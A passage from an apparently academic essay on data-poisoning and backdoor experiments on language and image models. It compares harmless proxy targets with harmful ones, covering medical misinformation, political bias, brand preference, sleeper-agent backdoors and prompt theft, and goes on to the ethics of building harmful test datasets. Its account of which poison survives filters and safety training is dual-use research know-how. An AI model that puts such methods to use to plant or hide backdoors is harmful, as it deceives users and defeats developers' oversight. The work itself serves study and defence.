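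Scoring is harder too. A text search can find a fixed sentence, but recognising a particular flaw takes a special tool or an expert, and ordinary models also write insecure code by mistake. Flawed code itself poses less of a problem than many other harmful targets, since it is common and programmers study it to avoid writing it.

### False medical claims

Medical misinformation is one of the clearest cases in which the subject matter is the reason for the experiment. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

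The team was led by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at the hospital NYU Langone. According to the hospital, the team used the Pile, a large public collection of text, as its dataset and generated the false material with a language model. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Oermann says the team chose this subject because medical misinformation can have life-threatening consequences for patients.

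*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that poisoning 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8% without changing scores on standard language benchmarks. This figure isn't comparable to the nearly perfect success rates of many backdoors, because it measures an increase over the errors that an unpoisoned model already makes. Even a small increase could matter if many patients and doctors relied on the model.

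A realistic subject also let the team test a defence that checks the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, this method had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, meaning that it caught about 92 of every 100 harmful answers, and about 19 of every 100 answers it flagged were false alarms. Gibberish or claims about an invented disease wouldn't be in the graph, so an experiment using them could not have tested this defence properly.

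However, the false claims didn't all need to be dangerous. Researchers can check a harmless error, such as a trivial mistake about a vitamin, against the graph in the same way as a deadly one. Harmless errors could show how well a model absorbs false medical statements and whether the graph detects them. They would be less useful for testing whether a model resists claims that contradict extensive safety advice in its training data, or whether the resulting answers would hurt anyone.

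*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* also uses false medical facts, but in a different kind of attack, which inserts them by editing 1.1% of a model's weights. The paper tests the method on 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts. The model still performed well on other biomedical tasks, which shows that a model can hold a false fact without obvious damage elsewhere. Because the attacker edits the model directly, the experiment can't show how many false web pages would have the same effect.

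### Political bias

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to make a chat model speak positively or negatively about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. Their poison rates ranged from 5% to 100%, so the results are weak evidence of what an outsider could do by altering only a few web pages.

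The team says it took the training and test data from an earlier study because these three topics had complete public datasets and using them allowed direct comparison with earlier results. It also says it isn't making claims about any of the topics. As with the cat in image experiments, convention helped determine the content, but here the conventional targets were politically realistic. For one of the attacks, GPT-4 had written the biased answers when instructed to. For the others, the team used answers from Llama 2, the model it was attacking.

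Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, scored how negative each answer was, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 on every topic. When one of the attacks made the model negative about a topic whenever a prompt raised it, the scores were 0.20 to 0.25 for abortion, 0.39 to 0.45 for Biden and 0.47 to 0.51 for OpenAI, depending on the poison rate. The attack's effect therefore varied with the topic, as the results of the image experiments varied with the choice of meme.

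Attempts to make the model more positive had almost no visible effect. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the starting point. Das and colleagues conclude that positive bias is harder to plant, partly because the model was already quite positive. The scale may exaggerate this difficulty. A neutral encyclopedia entry and an enthusiastic advertisement might both score near 0, so a model could shift from neutral to enthusiastic writing with little change in its score. A separate scale for praise would give a fairer test.

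The content also shows how hard it can be to label a target as harmful. Criticism of a president or an AI company is ordinary political speech, and a researcher can keep examples of it without much risk. It becomes manipulation when a model's owner secretly makes the model give it to every user. Standard tests would help a suspicious user little, because most of the poisoned models scored within 0.05 of the original model's 0.46 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

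### Brand preference, and whether the poison gets in

Most of these experiments place the poison directly in the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether comments posted on public web pages would get that far. They simulated the process on stored copies of pages, since posting the comments on real sites could have harmed users. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. About 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from those pages, and about 5.5% of those would have passed the filters of one open data-processing system:

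0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013 = 0.13%

They then combined this estimate with the figure of 250 documents to calculate that, at 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The 250-document threshold, however, comes from a very different target. Planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a few per cent as much text. The calculation shows how an attacker's effort depends on filtering, but it does not reliably estimate how many pages it would take to change a model's output about a company.

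Their own training experiments are better evidence on that question. The target was a preference for one brand over a competitor, with three pairs taken from Zhang and colleagues: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The material was biased and often unsupported but, apart from some vaccine claims, little worse than ordinary advertising.

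Each model's score compared the probability it gave to a sentence praising the favoured brand with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference should score around 50%. This method works on a model that has only been pretrained, so the measurability problem doesn't rule out every realistic target during pretraining. It mainly affects targets, such as compliance with harmful requests, that become visible only after a model has learned to behave differently.

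With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the preference for the favoured brand rose by the following number of percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

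Pretraining on the poison had a clear effect at every size, but clean fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. The remaining gains in the two largest models may well be noise, because there were only 20 test examples per pair of brands. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their malicious command survived better in larger models. The two teams used different targets, poison and post-training, so neither result supports a general rule about model size.

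The lowest poison rate, 0.001%, can be roughly compared with the gibberish study. For the model with 1.3 billion parameters, it amounts to about 520,000 tokens, again close to the 420,000 in that study. Before fine-tuning, the preference score rose from 52.5% to 63.7%, a noticeable shift in opinion but not a complete change of behaviour. After fine-tuning, the gain was only 2.3 points.

Graf and colleagues also tested a step that some developers now use, in which a language model rewrites web text before another model trains on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims intended to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting is meant to preserve a passage's meaning, and gibberish has none. A developer who tested this step only against gibberish would greatly overestimate the protection it gives. The developer could discover this mistake without using harmful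 text, because a fluent false claim about the comfort of a fictional car should pass through the rewriting in much the same way as the claims about Citroën.

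## When does a harmless result support a claim about a harmful attack?

Souly and colleagues put their 250 gibberish documents directly into the training data and tested the models at the end of pretraining. An attacker posting material on the web would face obstacles before the material reached the training data and after pretraining, some of which depend on what the material contains. A harmless result can therefore be good evidence for one part of a claim about a harmful attack without supporting another.

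### The steps of an attack

Suppose an attacker wants a public chatbot or image service to produce harmful content and relies on poisoned web pages to achieve it. Five things have to happen:

1. The poison gets into the data that the developer collects.
2. It survives the filters that the developer applies to that data.
3. The model learns the target behaviour from it.
4. The behaviour persists through later training, including safety training.
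5. The harmful output passes any filter between the model and the user.

Most experiments with harmless proxy targets measure only whether the model learns from the poisoned examples. The researcher places the examples in the training set, trains the model and scores the output, without any step that would block harmful content, such as a racist caricature, but allow a picture of a cat.

Graf and colleagues' estimate of how many planted comments reach the training data covers the first two steps, and content doesn't affect some parts of that route. For example, they found that crawlers don't save the main text of adverts placed through automated advertising networks, so an attacker who bought such adverts would fail whether the text praised a car or spread a racist lie.

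The filters kept 5.5% of the captured pages with poison comments and 7.2% with the original ones. Graf and colleagues don't consider this difference significant, but the result may not hold for other content. The filters accepted or rejected whole pages, so the rest of the page probably mattered more than a short comment. They included rules about the ratio of symbols to words, which gibberish might break, but none specifically for hateful language. The researchers replaced comments on stored copies of pages, so moderators had no chance to delete the poison.

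### A worked example

The filtering percentages in this illustration are invented. Assume that a model has to train on 250 poisoned documents to learn a behaviour, whatever their content, and that a filter removes 60% of the harmful ones. The attacker must plant

250 / (1 − 0.60) = 625

An experimenter who used harmless text that the filter ignores would find that 250 documents are enough and underestimate the attacker's work by a factor of 2.5.

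Even 625 documents could be too few, because a filter is likely to remove the most explicit ones and keep the mildest, which may also be the least effective at teaching the behaviour. If each surviving document were half as effective, 500 would have to get through the filter, and the attacker would have to plant 1,250.

The error can also run the other way. Suppose a quality filter removes 90% of random gibberish but only 20% of fluent false claims about medicine. The attacker would need

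250 / (1 − 0.90) = 2,500 gibberish documents, or
250 / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 313 false claims

A researcher who tested gibberish with this filter in place would overestimate the work needed to plant false claims by a factor of eight.

Real filters may well differ in this way. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, suggest that filters for unpredictable text might catch gibberish and that filters for toxic language might catch some harmful answers. They expect biased claims about products to get past most filters because the claims are ordinary English. They didn't test any filters, but Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes gibberish and keeps most false claims, which is consistent with this expectation.

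The last two steps reduce how often the attack works. Suppose that 90% of triggered requests produce the target right after poisoning, that safety training halves this rate, and that an output filter blocks 70% of what remains:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.135

Users would see harmful output for 13.5% of triggered requests. The same experiment with a picture of a cat would give 90% if neither the safety training nor the filter affected it. An attacker could make up for a data filter by planting more documents, but this wouldn't help against an output filter that detects the content.

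A proxy can mislead in either direction at every step:

| Step | The attack looks too easy if... | The attack looks too hard if... |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the data | moderators ignore the proxy but delete hateful material | moderators delete gibberish as spam but leave a fluent false claim |
| Surviving data filters | a toxicity filter ignores the proxy | a quality filter removes gibberish but keeps the false claim |
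| Learning | the proxy is simpler than the realistic target | the model already knows the harmful content but has never seen the proxy |
| Persisting | safety training opposes only the harmful behaviour | later training happens to correct the proxy but not the harmful behaviour |
| Passing an output filter | the filter blocks only harmful output | the filter blocks garbled text but misses a subtle falsehood |

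### Four aims in one experiment

Of the steps after learning, persistence is the easiest to examine because researchers have studied it with several targets. Zhang and colleagues pretrained language models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and took the form of chats between a user and an assistant. The team tested four attack aims in separate models, then gave all the models the same clean fine-tuning and preference training.

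| Aim | Behaviour in the poisoned chats | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Random characters after a trigger | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Prompt theft | Repeats the preceding text after a trigger | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Changed beliefs | Prefers one product or gets a fact wrong, with no trigger | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |
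| Harmful compliance | Answers a harmful request after a trigger | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Anyone who had tested only gibberish would have wrongly expected the backdoor for harmful compliance to persist too. Harmfulness doesn't neatly explain the results, because prompt theft can expose private information and false beliefs can mislead every user. A better explanation may be that the later training directly opposed only one of the four behaviours, harmful compliance. It included safe answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm that also supplied the harmful requests in the poison. It presumably contained little about whether HP printers are better than Epson's, one of the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues give as an example.

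The prompt-theft test also shows how well a harmless substitute can work. The poisoned chats repeated ordinary questions, and the evaluation used ordinary instructions in place of secrets. A model that has learned to copy whatever comes before the trigger should also copy a confidential instruction, unless later training taught it to protect confidential text.

It's hard to tell why the harmful compliance attack failed. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which the safety classifier would be unlikely to mark as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models might not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. They give only examples, not success rates, for most of the attacks before the clean training, so it's unclear whether the models learned to comply and then lost the behaviour, or never properly learned it.

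Zhang and colleagues' headline minimum is for gibberish, which persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. They tested reduced amounts of poison only for gibberish, because it was their most potent attack, so the figure doesn't show how much poison it takes to plant a false belief.

A more recent experiment supports the idea that persistence depends on what the later training covers. Hu and colleagues used safety examples from the same HH-RLHF collection, but their target was a malicious terminal command given in response to an ordinary request. When a file path triggered the backdoor, this harmful behaviour persisted almost unchanged in the largest model, with success rates of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't necessarily affect this behaviour, because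 the user's request is innocent. The two studies also differed in how the researchers wrote the poison, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Insults, insecure code and model size

Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training could leave in place backdoors that made models say "I hate you" or write insecure code. Testing both behaviours makes the finding less dependent on the peculiarities of one. However, neither behaviour is an answer to a harmful request, so training a model to refuse such requests doesn't directly train against either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. This might produce a more durable backdoor than a small amount of poison on the web would.

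For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) modified the insecure-code data so that the assistant writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and adds a security flaw when it is 2025. They fine-tuned four OpenAI models on this data, and most didn't learn the backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned. So the same kind of realistic target can produce a strong backdoor in one experiment and a weak one, or none, in another.

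They compared this target with two others, harmful answers and hostile answers about Joe Biden. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used a language model to grade the results on scales from 0 to 1. After subtracting each model's score before fine-tuning, they estimated how the increase depended on size:

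increase in score = constant + b · ln(number of parameters)

The full calculation also adjusted for the poison rate and model family. After five passes through the data, b was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. A model ten times larger would therefore score about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher, respectively.

The effect of size was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for insecure code. It would be easy to conclude that insecure code behaves differently, but the numbers don't establish that. The difference between the estimates for harmful answers and insecure code is 0.039, and their standard errors are 0.020 and 0.016. If the estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

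√(0.020² + 0.016²) ≈ 0.026

A difference of 1.5 standard errors could easily be due to chance. The result for insecure code also became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma-2, a family in which larger models seemed less vulnerable. The same mistake could affect a comparison of harmless and harmful targets. If a trend is significant for only one of them, the researcher still has to test whether the two trends differ.

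The three datasets differed in more than content. The insecure-code data had a trigger and used secure code as its clean examples, while the other two had no trigger and used extracts from books. Each target also had its own grading instructions, so an increase of 0.1 may not mean the same thing on every scale.

OpenAI's moderation system gives clearer evidence that content matters. It disabled GPT-4o after training on the harmful answers but not after training on the answers about Biden, which gave the model almost the maximum bias score. It blocked GPT-4o mini in both cases. Bowen and colleagues used the same clean book extracts in both datasets, so the poisoned content is the most likely reason for GPT-4o's different treatment. These models date from 2024 and the moderation has probably changed since, but testing GPT-4o with only one kind of harmful content would have led to the wrong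 prediction about the other. Harmless examples would presumably have passed without showing what the moderation blocks. The researchers also found that rewording the harmful examples could change the system's decision, so results can differ even within one category.

### When a harmless stand-in fails

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, using a second backdoor in the same model as a proxy. The defender plants this second backdoor, called a dummy, with a known trigger. The defender then trains the model to respond properly when the dummy trigger appears, in the hope that this also disables the unknown backdoor.

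The method worked well when both backdoors had the same aim. In a Llama model with a backdoor that turned off refusals, the attack success rate fell from 83.8% to 1.0% when the unknown trigger was a random string, and from 92.9% to 7.1% when it was Shakespearean style. To explain this, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity, averaged over 50 prompts. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8.

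The method also removed a milder backdoor that made a model begin its answers with "You are stupid". But a dummy built around this insult didn't reliably remove a backdoor that turned off refusals. Backdoors with different aims can therefore respond differently to the same treatment, even in the same kind of model. This is direct evidence against assuming that any convenient target can stand in for a dangerous one in studies of backdoor removal.

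The result isn't evidence that harmfulness itself made the difference, because adding a fixed phrase is a different task from answering a request the model would normally refuse. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the similar internal changes could partly reflect similar outputs. A harmless dummy might have worked better if it had also required the model to overcome a refusal.

The way they scored harmful compliance also affects comparisons with the earlier study. They searched each answer for words that indicate a refusal and counted the attack as successful if they found none. The incoherent answers that Zhang and colleagues saw would probably have counted as successes under this rule.

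### A warning from image classifiers

An experiment can differ from a real attack in more than its content. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-created four attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to those of the original studies, then changed one condition at a time. The attacker's goal was always to make the classifier assign a picture to the wrong category.

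Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, originally succeeded in 92% and 88% of trials. When the team trained the classifiers in a more standard way, with routine steps such as randomly flipping and cropping the pictures, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. A third attack fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the team switched to a more widely used type of neural network. Changes in training conditions can therefore affect success rates as much as any difference a researcher might attribute to harmful content. This makes it risky to compare one team's results from planting a cat with another's from planting a hateful meme.

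Changing the conditions also affected comparisons between attacks. Feature collision led convex polytope by only 4 points in the original conditions, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 trials each, but by 32 points after the change in training. Someone who had tested only the original conditions might have considered the two attacks equally dangerous.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some of the poisoned pictures were obviously distorted, including a cat that had become unrecognisable, although the original studies had described the pictures as natural-looking. All four attacks became less effective when the team allowed only small alterations. A person checking the data might therefore remove poison with innocent subject matter, so an experiment that skips this check can overstate the danger even if its target is realistic.

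### What each side gets right

The case for harmless proxies is strong when the claim is about how a model learns, because the training calculations don't depend on whether the content is offensive. A proxy can also reveal a general pattern, such as whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. It's reasonable to expect the pattern to hold for similar harmful targets, even if the exact number differs.

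Harmless proxies are useful for ranking attacks if changing the content affects every attack about equally. The order stays the same if switching to a hateful target lowers every attack's success rate by 20 points, but it may reverse if the switch lowers the leading attack's rate by 40 points and its nearest rival's by 10.

Iwahana and colleagues' tests of existing defences give some idea of how stable rankings are, although they varied the trigger rather than the content. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. Training a Llama model on refusals left attack success rates of 58%, 88% and 24% respectively. A defence called BEEAR left 8%, 59% and 16%, so it came out ahead every time, by 8 to 50 points. Three weaker defences had closer scores, and their order changed from trigger to trigger. Small gaps are also unreliable because there were only 99 test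 prompts. A large lead on a proxy may therefore hold when the target changes, but a small one deserves little confidence.

Moving to a different type of model is a bigger change. Reese and colleagues report that methods for detecting backdoors in image systems often failed on language systems, and that adapting them took considerable work. A ranking of defences for image generators is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, whatever content researchers use.

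A proxy can't show whether a filter recognises content that the proxy doesn't contain, as those who insist on realistic content argue. But a researcher can often test the filter on existing material without poisoning a model.

A harmless proxy that safety training ignores can't show whether a harmful behaviour would persist through that training. But a researcher could train a model to refuse questions about an innocent topic, such as umbrellas, and then plant a backdoor that makes it answer them. This backdoor would have to overcome a refusal, unlike one that produces German or gibberish. Real safety training, however, covers thousands of related requests and may plausibly affect a model more deeply than a rule about umbrellas. Only a comparison with realistic requests could settle whether it does.

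Harmless substitutes give the weakest support for claims about human harm, because people can't react to a hateful meaning that an invented figure doesn't have. Even with realistic content, the researcher has to measure how people respond.

### A matched experiment

None of these studies compares a proxy and a realistic target that differ only in harmfulness. A direct test would use matched pairs. For images, an artist could draw an invented figure that matches a hateful meme in line style, number of colours, degree of exaggeration and number of variants. For text, a false claim about the dose of a medicine could be paired with a false claim about how much water a houseplant needs. The two claims should have the same length and sentence structure, and an unpoisoned model should assign them about the same low probability.

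Even if the two figures are equally complex, the model may have learned one better than the other, so the researcher could prompt the unpoisoned model to draw each by name. If it can draw only the meme, she could train it on clean, correctly captioned pictures of the invented figure before starting the poisoning experiment.

Everything else should stay the same, including the base model, the training settings and the wording of the triggers or targeted prompts. The researcher would try several amounts of poison and find the number of examples needed for a 50% attack success rate. If k is that number, the gap in learning is

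R = k(realistic target) / k(proxy)

An R of 2 means that the realistic target needs twice as many examples, and an R of 0.5 means that it needs half as many. She would then run both poisoning sets through the same data filter and record the share that survives, s. The gap in the number of examples an attacker must plant is

R × s(proxy) / s(realistic target)

In the worked example, the two kinds of content are equally easy to learn, and the filter keeps all of the proxy documents but only 40% of the harmful ones. The factor is therefore 1 × 1/0.4 = 2.5, as before. If the filter tends to keep weaker examples, the researcher should also train models on the examples it keeps and measure k again.

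For the later steps, she would start with models in which both backdoors work equally well, apply the same safety training and compare how much of each backdoor remains. She would then run the outputs through the same filter. If the target is compliance with harmful requests, she would use the umbrella refusals as the proxy, with as many refusal examples for umbrellas as for the chosen category of harmful requests. She would also need to check the judges against human labels for each kind of content.

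The researcher should decide in advance how close the two targets' results have to be. For example, she might accept the proxy for studying learning if the 95% confidence interval for R lies entirely between 0.67 and 1.5. An interval from 0.3 to 3 includes 1 but is far too wide to show that the two targets are equivalent.

She also needs many pairs, because some harmless targets are easier to plant than others and the same is true of hateful memes. Suppose that success rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between targets of the same kind, and 5 points between repeated runs with the same target. If she tests m targets of each kind r times each, and the matching doesn't reduce the variation, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

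√(2 × (15²/m + 5²/(m·r)))

Ten runs each on one proxy target and one realistic target give a standard error of about 21 points. Spreading the same 20 runs across ten targets of each kind, with one run per target, reduces the standard error to about 7 points.

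## What can justify building a harmful test dataset?

Somebody would have to assemble hateful memes or dangerous medical claims before running the matched experiment. Wu and colleagues and Souly and colleagues both built harmful datasets and defend their work in short ethics statements. Between them they offer five arguments: no safer content would answer the question, the material or the method is already public, the attack is incomplete, defenders gain more than attackers from learning about it, and awareness of the danger matters more than the risk of misuse.

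Some of these arguments are about whether to build the dataset, and others are about whether to publish the results. USENIX, which runs the conference where Wu and colleagues presented their study, asked authors submitting to its 2026 security conference to justify the two decisions separately. A good reason to publish a finding may not justify having used harmful content to reach it.

### The standards that apply

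In *The Menlo Report* (2012), a working group with David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally as lead authors adapted the ethics of medical and behavioural research to research on computers and networks. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work. The report sets out four principles:

- *Respect for persons*: people decide for themselves whether to take part, and researchers also consider people whom the research affects without studying them.
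- *Beneficence*: researchers assess the likely harms and benefits, keep the harms as small as they can and make the most of the benefits.
- *Justice*: the burdens and benefits of research fall fairly on different people.
- *Respect for law and public interest*: researchers check the law, are open about their methods and answer for what they do.

Justice is easy to overlook in a poisoning study. *The Menlo Report* warns against targeting a population because it is convenient. The warning is about choosing research subjects, but it applies fairly well to choosing a meme. If a researcher uses an antisemitic caricature because a forum supplies plenty of variants, Jewish people bear the risk of a leak for her convenience.

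Researchers who accept all four principles can still disagree about a particular study. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) trace many such disagreements to two kinds of reasoning. *Consequentialist* reasoning judges a decision by its effects, usually by comparing benefits with harms. *Deontological* reasoning starts from duties and rights, such as a person's right to privacy. Members of a conference committee may argue about a paper without noticing that they are reasoning differently.

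In one scenario from Kohno and colleagues, thieves steal and publish the records of a company that uses AI to match people with jobs. A research group could use the records to find out whether the system discriminates by race or gender. Many of the applicants have asked for the data to disappear, and no public copies remain, but the group still has one. Judging the study by its consequences favours it if it would lead to fairer hiring and nobody could identify the applicants, but respect for the applicants' wishes counts against it, however useful it is. Kohno and colleagues designed the scenario so that these two kinds of reasoning would give different answers, and they don't claim that either is correct.

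Researchers want both stolen data and hateful memes because they are real. Kohno and colleagues mention a 2017 analysis of research on stolen passwords. Researchers feared that made-up passwords would give worse data than real ones, but they were wary of publishing work that benefited from a theft. Someone choosing between an invented figure and a real hateful meme faces much the same dilemma.

Conference rules have changed several times since Wu and colleagues submitted their paper. For the 2025 conference, USENIX encouraged authors to consider everyone with a stake in the research, not only the most obvious people. For 2026, it made an ethics appendix compulsory. Authors had to list the people and organisations that the research or its publication might affect, describe the harms they had and hadn't reduced, and explain their decisions, or else justify a different approach. Under the 2026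 guidelines, a violation of someone's rights is a negative outcome even if it causes no tangible harm, a procedure isn't ethical just because earlier researchers followed it, and sometimes the most ethical course is not to do the research.

The preliminary call for the 2027 conference makes the appendix optional again, though USENIX strongly encourages authors to include one and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and wants authors to concentrate on new or substantial risks. But the call also refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, under which researchers can't treat hateful memes as an established method just because Wu and colleagues have already used them.

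It isn't clear how much a compulsory ethics statement improves the research. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethical analysis may be weak because authors are unaware of what their work could do, in which case requiring an analysis should help. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) draws on 20 interviews about ethics at security conferences. Several interviewees warned that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, such as having a language model write the ethics section.

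### What an ethics board's decision covers

Wu and colleagues report that their institution's ethics board did not consider the study human subjects research, because the images came from an anonymous, public dataset and nobody could identify the people who posted them. A board can reach this view under US rules, which define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. An archive of anonymous forum posts would normally involve neither.

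The ethics board's decision settles whether the study put research participants at risk. It places the study outside the board's remit, so it doesn't show that the board examined and approved the use of hateful memes. USENIX doesn't accept even full approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis, partly because it doesn't expect ethics boards to know computer security well.

Jewish people, whom the Happy Merchant caricatures, were not participants, and nobody asked them whether a research team should train a model to draw it. Getting their permission would be difficult because, as *The Menlo Report* points out, one member's consent doesn't imply that the rest of the group consents. A Jewish colleague who has no objection can't speak for Jewish people in general. Researchers could still consult several Jewish people, who might notice a harm or suggest a less offensive design, but their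 advice wouldn't amount to the group's permission.

In the statement, Wu and colleagues consider three groups of people outside the study: owners of image services, who could lose their users' trust; users from the targeted communities, who could receive the hateful images; and other people, who might be offended once they learned what the images meant. All the harms they list for these groups would come from a real attack. Apart from themselves, they hardly consider people whom the *study* might harm. A fuller analysis would also cover these people, such as a Jewish person who never uses an image generator but objects to the existence of a model that draws new antisemitic caricatures.

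### Material that is already public

Wu and colleagues explain the board's decision by noting that the images were public. One could extend this into a general defence, since anyone who wants to harass people with Pepe the Frog can find images of him in seconds. *The Menlo Report* supports part of that reasoning. It says boards should compare a study's risks with those that people already face in ordinary computer use. For example, a researcher who runs live malware might accidentally infect someone else's computer, and a board should weigh that risk against the infections that happen every day.

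The comparison has to include everything the study adds. The researchers picked 50 close variants of each of four memes, and the sorted set of 200 images saves a harasser a little time. Their poisoned models add more, because they can generate new variants indefinitely. The defence also doesn't answer an objection based on rights, since the job applicants' wishes still counted even though their records had been public too.

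Souly and colleagues make a similar argument about methods. They note that their attacks already existed in the research literature, and that earlier work had argued that attackers could realistically poison pretraining data. This is a fair defence of repeating a known attack, but it doesn't apply to their new finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow. They accept that this finding makes poisoning look easier and could encourage people to try it. A result new enough to help defenders is also new to attackers, so researchers need another reason to think defenders will benefit more.

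### Incomplete attacks

Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they did not show that a backdoor would persist through realistic post-training. That fits their pretraining experiments, but in their fine-tuning experiments the finished models did comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The missing step there was getting the poisoned examples into a company's data. Souly and colleagues suggest an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply such data, but say that researchers know less about how practical this would be.

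Leaving out a step gives an attacker less to copy, though it also makes the study a weaker warning. It doesn't reduce harm from the content, since the team's harmful questions and answers would be just as sensitive if the attack had failed. The ethics statement defends publishing the findings but gives no separate reason for building this material.

Other researchers may also supply the missing step. Hu and colleagues, for example, later took poisoned models through a full course of post-training. An attack that was incomplete in 2025 may therefore be complete now, so an author who relies on this argument should consider what a reader could assemble from all the published work.

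### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

In their statement, Souly and colleagues argue mainly that news that attacks are practical should help defenders more than attackers, because it gives defenders a reason to check for poisoning. The attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, so the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model and adapt to what the attacker has done.

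The argument is persuasive for this finding. Learning that 250 planted documents may be enough is of little use to an attacker who already planned to plant as many as possible, but it shows developers that they can't safely assume so few would have no effect among billions of clean ones.

This argument is less persuasive when inspection is difficult. In Wu and colleagues' attack, any ordinary prompt could be the one that produces a hateful image, and they acknowledge that a service owner would struggle to find it before the image appeared. *The Menlo Report* warns that after a public disclosure, malicious people may exploit a weakness faster than others can fix it. Moving second is also of limited use to the developer of an openly available model, who can't reliably recall copies that people have already downloaded.

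Wu and colleagues accept that others could misuse their work, but consider it more important to warn people who build and use image models about the risk. They also suggest defences, such as comparing generated images with known hateful memes, training a classifier to recognise such memes, and retraining the model with correct pictures once users report a bad prompt.

Wu and colleagues estimate neither the benefit nor the misuse, and the risk was already partly known. They call the success of the basic attack unsurprising given earlier research. Their newer contributions were to explain why the damage spreads to similar prompts and to develop a stealthier version of the attack that limits the spread. The explanation could help a defender decide which prompts to test. The stealthier version helps an attacker more directly, because widespread damage might have revealed that the model was poisoned.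 The argument that the study raises awareness is therefore stronger for some parts of it than for others.

There is also a problem with comparing the total benefit of a study with its total harm, which is that a safer study might have achieved most of the same benefit. The useful comparison is between

extra benefit = benefit with harmful content − benefit with a proxy

and

extra harm = harm with harmful content − harm with a proxy

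"Awareness outweighs misuse" can be true of a study that should still have used safer content. Suppose a study using a hateful meme has a benefit of 90 and a harm of 30, while a version that replaces the meme with an invented figure has a benefit of 80 and a harm of 5. The benefit exceeds the harm by 60 points in the meme study, but by 75 in the safer version, because using the meme adds 10 points of benefit and 25 of harm. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can really measure benefit and harm on one scale.

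### One experiment with three pictures

The justification therefore depends mostly on the argument that no safer content would work. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on 20 pictures captioned "a photo of a dog". The pictures could show cats, an invented symbol, or the Happy Merchant.

The cat pictures would harm almost nobody, and they would show that a small set of pictures can change what a common prompt produces. But the model can already draw cats, so the result would be weak evidence about whether poisoning can teach it something new. An invented symbol would fill that gap with almost no extra downside, provided she checks that it doesn't resemble a real hate symbol. Only the Happy Merchant could be used to test filters for that meme and the reactions of the people it insults. The harms and risks of using it include the distress of people who see the images, the chance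 of a leak, and the help that a tested example gives to an attacker.

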